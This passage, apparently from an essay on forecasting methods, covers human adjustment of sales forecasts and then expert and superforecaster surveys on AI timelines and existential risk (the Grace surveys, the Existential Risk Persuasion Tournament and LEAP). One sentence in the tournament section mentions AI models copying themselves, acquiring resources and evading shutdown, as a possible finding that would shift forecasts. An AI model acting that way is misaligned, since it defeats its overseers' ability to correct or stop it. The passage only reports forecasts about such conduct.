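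More than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, the software forecasts 600 units, the forecaster raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. The error grows from 20 units to 70, or from about 3% of sales to 12%. A change in the right direction can also increase the error. Raising 600 to 650 reduces the error only if sales exceed 625, the midpoint. If the company sells 610, the forecaster was right to expect more than 600, but the error still grows from 10 units to 40.

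Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. In the working paper, 43% of the upward changes that came straight after a change in the wrong direction were also wrong, which is hard to explain if the forecasters were merely early and the extra sales arrived a month later.

The manufacturers' larger upward changes were also more likely to go in the right direction, with 74% of the larger half doing so compared with 55% of the smaller half. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the IJF's version of the study, concluded that small changes often damaged accuracy. Forecasters need some nerve to make a big change that their managers will notice, so they probably save it for when they have solid information. Many small changes looked like tinkering, and a consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in meetings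 tended to adjust more of the products that came up early, before they got tired.

The retailer's upward changes doubled the average error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. But the staff were often estimating how much stock to hold so that the shops would rarely run out, which is a higher number than expected sales. If expected sales are 500 and the shop wants enough stock for all but the busiest weeks, 550 may be a sensible answer, but a researcher who compares it with actual sales will usually record an error. Fildes and Goodwin therefore withdrew the accusation of bad forecasting. They still criticised the retailer for calling these figures forecasts, which could mislead other managers, and for never working out what risk of running out it was willing to accept. Fahimnia and co-authors, in the IJF's special issue, also found that forecasters overestimate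 sales because they fail to separate sales forecasts from demand plans.

### Forecast value added

Forecast value added is the gain or loss in accuracy from adjusting a forecast. In the IJF paper *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in a common framework. Adjustment typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, though results varied between the six datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward adjustments typically improved it, especially when they were large.

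People are asked to adjust forecasts because they know things the software does not. The more damaging finding of Fildes and colleagues is that there was only weak evidence that forecasters used this knowledge well. They seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use in predicting future sales. These included the software's current forecast, the last forecast error and the last adjustment, according to an earlier draft that Doherty quotes in the critique below. One adjustment tended to lead to another, mostly in the same direction.

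Predictable mistakes can be corrected, and Fildes and colleagues found that a debiasing procedure improved the adjusted forecasts. If a company's upward adjustments have usually been twice as large as they should have been, it can halve the next one, so that a forecast raised from 600 to 650 becomes 625. That is also the average of the software's forecast and the forecaster's, so halving an adjustment is a way of combining forecasts.

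In *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (*Foresight*, 2024), Doherty argues that companies should not manage by this measure. Doherty works for Lokad, a firm that optimises supply chains by other methods. The main objection is that accuracy is the wrong target, because a company wants profit and a more accurate forecast may cost more than it earns. Doherty also argues that the measure cannot separate insight from luck. If marketing raises a forecast because of a new slogan and sales rise, the slogan may have had nothing to do with it. Departments that know they will be judged on value added also have a reason to adjust forecasts just to look useful.

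*Foresight* published the critique with commentaries, and defenders of forecast value added have answers to much of it. Michael Gilliland, whose 2010 book popularised the measure, had already written that a company should compare any gain in accuracy with its cost, and should measure for long enough to rule out chance. At the institute's 2024 symposium, according to Lokad, the consultant Nicolas Vandeput proposed that software make the first forecast, people add information the software lacked, and the company track the value of each addition.

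Doherty is right that accuracy is only a means to an end, and the retailer's staff were in effect acting on that view. But their case also shows the danger of combining the demand forecast with the decision about how much to stock. Fildes and Goodwin advise estimating the most likely demand first and allowing for the costs of too much or too little stock afterwards, so that somebody can still check the forecast. The argument about luck goes too far, because luck may explain one good adjustment but not thousands of large changes that went in the right direction about three times in four.

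Researchers can't tell from the records why those changes worked. The companies kept the software's original forecasts, so researchers know how much each adjustment helped or hurt, but none of the six datasets recorded the forecasters' reasons. A forecaster may have had news about a customer, or may have noticed that the software was performing badly. At the retailer, repeating the last week's sales was more accurate than the software, so some adjustments may have corrected poor software forecasts. The forecasters also chose which figures to change and by how much. Large changes did well because people made them when they were sure, so a manager who ordered staff to make larger changes should not expect the same success. Forecasts can also affect sales, since a company that forecasts low may stock too little and then sell little. An experiment that randomly assigned products to adjustment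 or no adjustment could settle some of these questions.

These studies mostly compare people with simple software. Fildes and colleagues also summarise an IJF study in which Abolghasemi and co-authors tested older language models on retail sales and found that they did not consistently beat people either. By mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that Mellers and Tetlock founded, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone. It adds that professionals had led the bots "by a large margin" in Metaculus's quarterly contests. However, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie on Metaculus questions from May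 to August 2026, with a team of ten professionals only 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots.

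## Surveys and tournaments on AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing every job better than a person. Nothing like it has happened before, so forecasters have to rely on judgment. Three large projects have asked experts for such forecasts. Katja Grace and co-authors survey AI researchers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters argued with one another for four months in 2022, and the IJF published the tournament's first results in 2025. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same experts repeatedly since June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute organised both the tournament and LEAP.

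All three share something with the Delphi method.

| | Delphi at RAND | Researcher surveys | Tournament | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Four | One per edition | Four stages | Monthly surveys, some questions repeated |
| Anonymity | Yes | Respondents have no contact | Mostly, behind usernames | Panellists answer separately |
| Feedback | Median and quartiles | None | Other people's forecasts and arguments | Published results, and scores once outcomes are known |
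| Reasons | Organisers pass on dissenters' reasons | Not exchanged | Exchanged, with bonuses for persuasive ones | Collected and summarised |
| Scoring | None | None | Accuracy, and skill at predicting other people's forecasts | Pay depends on a proper scoring rule |

The organisers credit research other than Delphi, and these similarities don't mean that anyone copied it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, set out a plan for tournaments of this kind. For questions that nobody can score for decades, they propose "reciprocal scoring", in which forecasters predict the median forecast of another skilled group. They trace the idea to John Maynard Keynes's imaginary beauty contest, where players win by guessing which faces the other players will pick. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, cite Brier's 1950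 paper for their scoring. They present LEAP as a remedy for weaknesses in earlier AI surveys, such as ambiguous questions and pay that did not depend on accuracy.

### One-round surveys of AI researchers

Grace and co-authors surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest of these surveys, which 2,778 people answered in October 2023. All had published at leading AI venues the year before. For each event, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, much as Cooke recommends.

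The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022 the date had been 2060. But some respondents were asked about every occupation instead of every task, and their date was 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, because jobs consist of tasks and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't claim to know the reason. They point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that people who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon.

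The forecasts also depended on the form in which respondents gave them. Half the respondents named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that the event would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the forecasts reached a 50% chance at 17 years among respondents who named years and at 34 years among those who gave probabilities.

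The date of 2047 therefore depends a good deal on the mix of questions. Changes between editions are stronger evidence, since the wording stayed nearly the same. Even the 34 years from the more cautious half in 2023 was shorter than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022. But opinion has not moved steadily in one direction, since 15 of the 18 tasks on the 2016 questionnaire had later dates in the newer surveys.

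The closest thing to a second round came in 2019, when *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) recontacted people who had answered in 2016. Three years of news separated the two surveys, so respondents may have changed their answers because of new evidence rather than a second look at the old. They may also have known little about their colleagues' opinions. In the preprint of the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 44% of those asked thought they did not differ much from the typical researcher on when machines would outperform people at every task. Only 10% thought they differed a lot. The forecasts varied very widely, which a Delphi panel would have learned before its next round.

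### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments before settling their forecasts. The organisers offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well. Such predictions can be scored within days, but if everyone shares an error, a forecaster scores better by predicting it than by avoiding it.

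According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

There is little reason to trust either figure to the decimal place. In a related survey, members of the public gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with a few examples of rare events to guide them, the median was 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute expected this effect to be weaker among the tournament's participants, who had thought more about the subject or were more used to probabilities. That is likely,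 but even a far smaller effect could exceed the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

The experts were also unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to one commenter's account of the report, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out before the end.

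### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in their IJF paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that people who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

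Some participants had more ordinary explanations. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the original reasoning had faded. The same participant recalled struggling through hastily written notes from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to arguments this complicated.

A smaller follow-up suggests that better conversation would not have been enough to resolve the disagreement. Ezra Karger, the IJF paper's lead author, describes it in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Of the 22 participants, some put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and others at about 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they came to understand one another's arguments, but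 they still converged very little.

The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the matter. The best of these was expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point. For example, the sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, but they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. The two sides also differed little on timelines. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100.

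This deadlock matters for Delphi because the theory of errors works only if people can tell which of them know less and should revise their forecasts. In the tournament, the experts knew the subject and the superforecasters had better forecasting records, so each group could reasonably wait for the other to revise. The forecasts of RAND's panellists in 1964 did converge on questions equally far in the future, but those panellists saw a single group median, and many of them worked for or advised the same organisation.

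The tournament shows that several rounds, anonymity and an exchange of reasons don't reliably produce agreement. Disagreement may not be a bad thing, since the RAND panel's forecasts for the IQ machine converged but became less accurate. The tournament doesn't refute the theory of errors, which concerns accuracy, and nobody can yet score forecasts for 2100.

### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

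By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individuals could not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

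The simple rules had an easy time of it, since many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or figures that change slowly. AI was different. On four measures of AI progress, the participants gave these chances to what actually happened:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
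| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad question asked for a year, but we can score the answers as yes-or-no forecasts. The superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The logarithmic scores are 3.77 and 2.45. The two forecasts are almost equally bad by the Brier score, but the experts' advantage is larger by the logarithmic score because they thought the event nearly four times as likely.

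Luck played some part in the timing. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that Google's and OpenAI's systems solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. A harder set might have delayed the medal, though probably not for long, because two Chinese companies announced perfect scores in July 2026, as AFP reported that month in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The four surprises are also closer to one than to four independent ones, because the same advances in language models led to all four.

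Experts' forecasts on climate technology suggest that they may have been more accurate on AI because specialists expect their own field to move quickly, rather than because they understood AI better. On climate, the same optimism made their forecasts worse. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did.

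The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust, but accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-run risk. Selecting an elite crowd, which worked well for geopolitical questions that resolved within a year, therefore does not help to choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

A separate AI Digest survey of 421 people had the same difficulty. Epoch AI analysed the results and found that the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were good on most technical benchmarks. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, for example, the median forecast was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%. Respondents were much less accurate about money, expecting three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. People who expected machines to match humans at every task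 by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP began with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and panellists explained their forecasts in writing. About 7% of the people on the organisers' lists for the four main groups took part (280 of 4,013). Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to better represent the people they had set out to reach, and their main conclusions did not change. Reweighting can correct for recorded characteristics such as profession, but not for unrecorded ones such as interest in AI.

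In spring 2026 the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The organisers defined AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a top-tenth professional, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert thought AGI 80% likely before 2100 and, assuming it arrives by then, gave 2050 as the date. Combining these two medians gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, which becomes 60% without it, so the overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also thought AGI 80% likely before 2100, and their date on the same assumption was 2047.

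Several of the panel's nearer-term forecasts already look too cautious. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that models reached 94% by September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert predicted scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on a set of hard programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarterly set soon after the survey closed, although the problems change and later sets may be harder.

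The spring survey also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and rose to 3.1 hours before the survey closed three weeks later.

LEAP also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, only one of which had been solved. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

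A 60% forecast that comes true gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is respectable. But the event came 14 years before the deadline, and the experts had thought an early solution unlikely. Bazir's news summary of the results gives their forecast for 2030 as 20%, which would score 0.64. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter because the AI must settle one of the problems by itself, and 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030. The researchers whom Grace and co-authors surveyed in 2023 had estimated a 50% chance of solving such problems within 27 years.

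A forecast for 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030. Early misses like these will therefore nearly all be underestimates of progress, even if the panel has no bias. This doesn't excuse the size of the error on FrontierMath, where AI passed the 2030 forecast by a wide margin about a year after the experts made it. But a fair assessment of the panel has to include the forecasts that are still open.

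LEAP has begun to repeat questions, which brings it closer to Delphi. In 2025 and again nine months later, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Between the two rounds, the organisers published the first results, as in a Delphi study, but new AI systems also appeared. It is therefore impossible to tell whether panellists were responding to one another or to the news.

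### What the 23% meant

LEAP's most quoted result came from a question about three scenarios for AI in 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. The experts had actually forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI's progress, not the probability of each scenario. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), quotes the question.

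The difference can be large. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario, with the rest disagreeing about what they have seen. If it doesn't happen, she expects 15% to choose it anyway. Her expected share is

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%.

A reader who took her answer of 21.5% for a probability would think her more than twice as confident in rapid progress as she is. Another panellist might give rapid progress a 25% chance and expect the panel to judge more accurately, with 80% choosing it if it happens and 2% if it does not. He would also answer 21.5%, so readers cannot infer either panellist's probability from the answer alone.

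The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), adds that the expected share is the best answer only because LEAP scored the question by squared error. If LEAP had used absolute error, the first panellist should have answered 15%, the share she thinks most likely. Few panellists can have worked this out, especially as the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question.

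The institute asked about a vote because people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true. A direct question would then have no agreed answer, and the organisers could not pay panellists for accuracy, whereas a count of votes would give them an agreed answer. Karger also argued that a prediction of what other experts will say is useful when it comes from somebody stubborn, whose own opinion would not change whatever happened. Karger added that the report's main findings rested on several other questions. Titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, and by early December 2025 the institute had corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

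The correction made the report accurate but couldn't recover the probabilities most readers wanted. It also didn't resolve another complaint in the original post, that no option describes a standstill. Even the slow scenario has AI doing about half of day-long freelance programming jobs and robots unloading dishwashers in some homes. This set of scenarios may have nudged panellists towards expecting more progress. A co-author of the report replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened, and that no short list could cover every possibility.

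The institute's researchers have since asked about the same scenarios directly. In Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61.4%, while the average LEAP expert had expected those two scenarios to get 72% of the vote. The respondents were different people, so the gap does not measure the effect of the wording. To measure it, LEAP could ask the same panellists both questions, much as titotal suggested, and base their pay on their answers about the vote.
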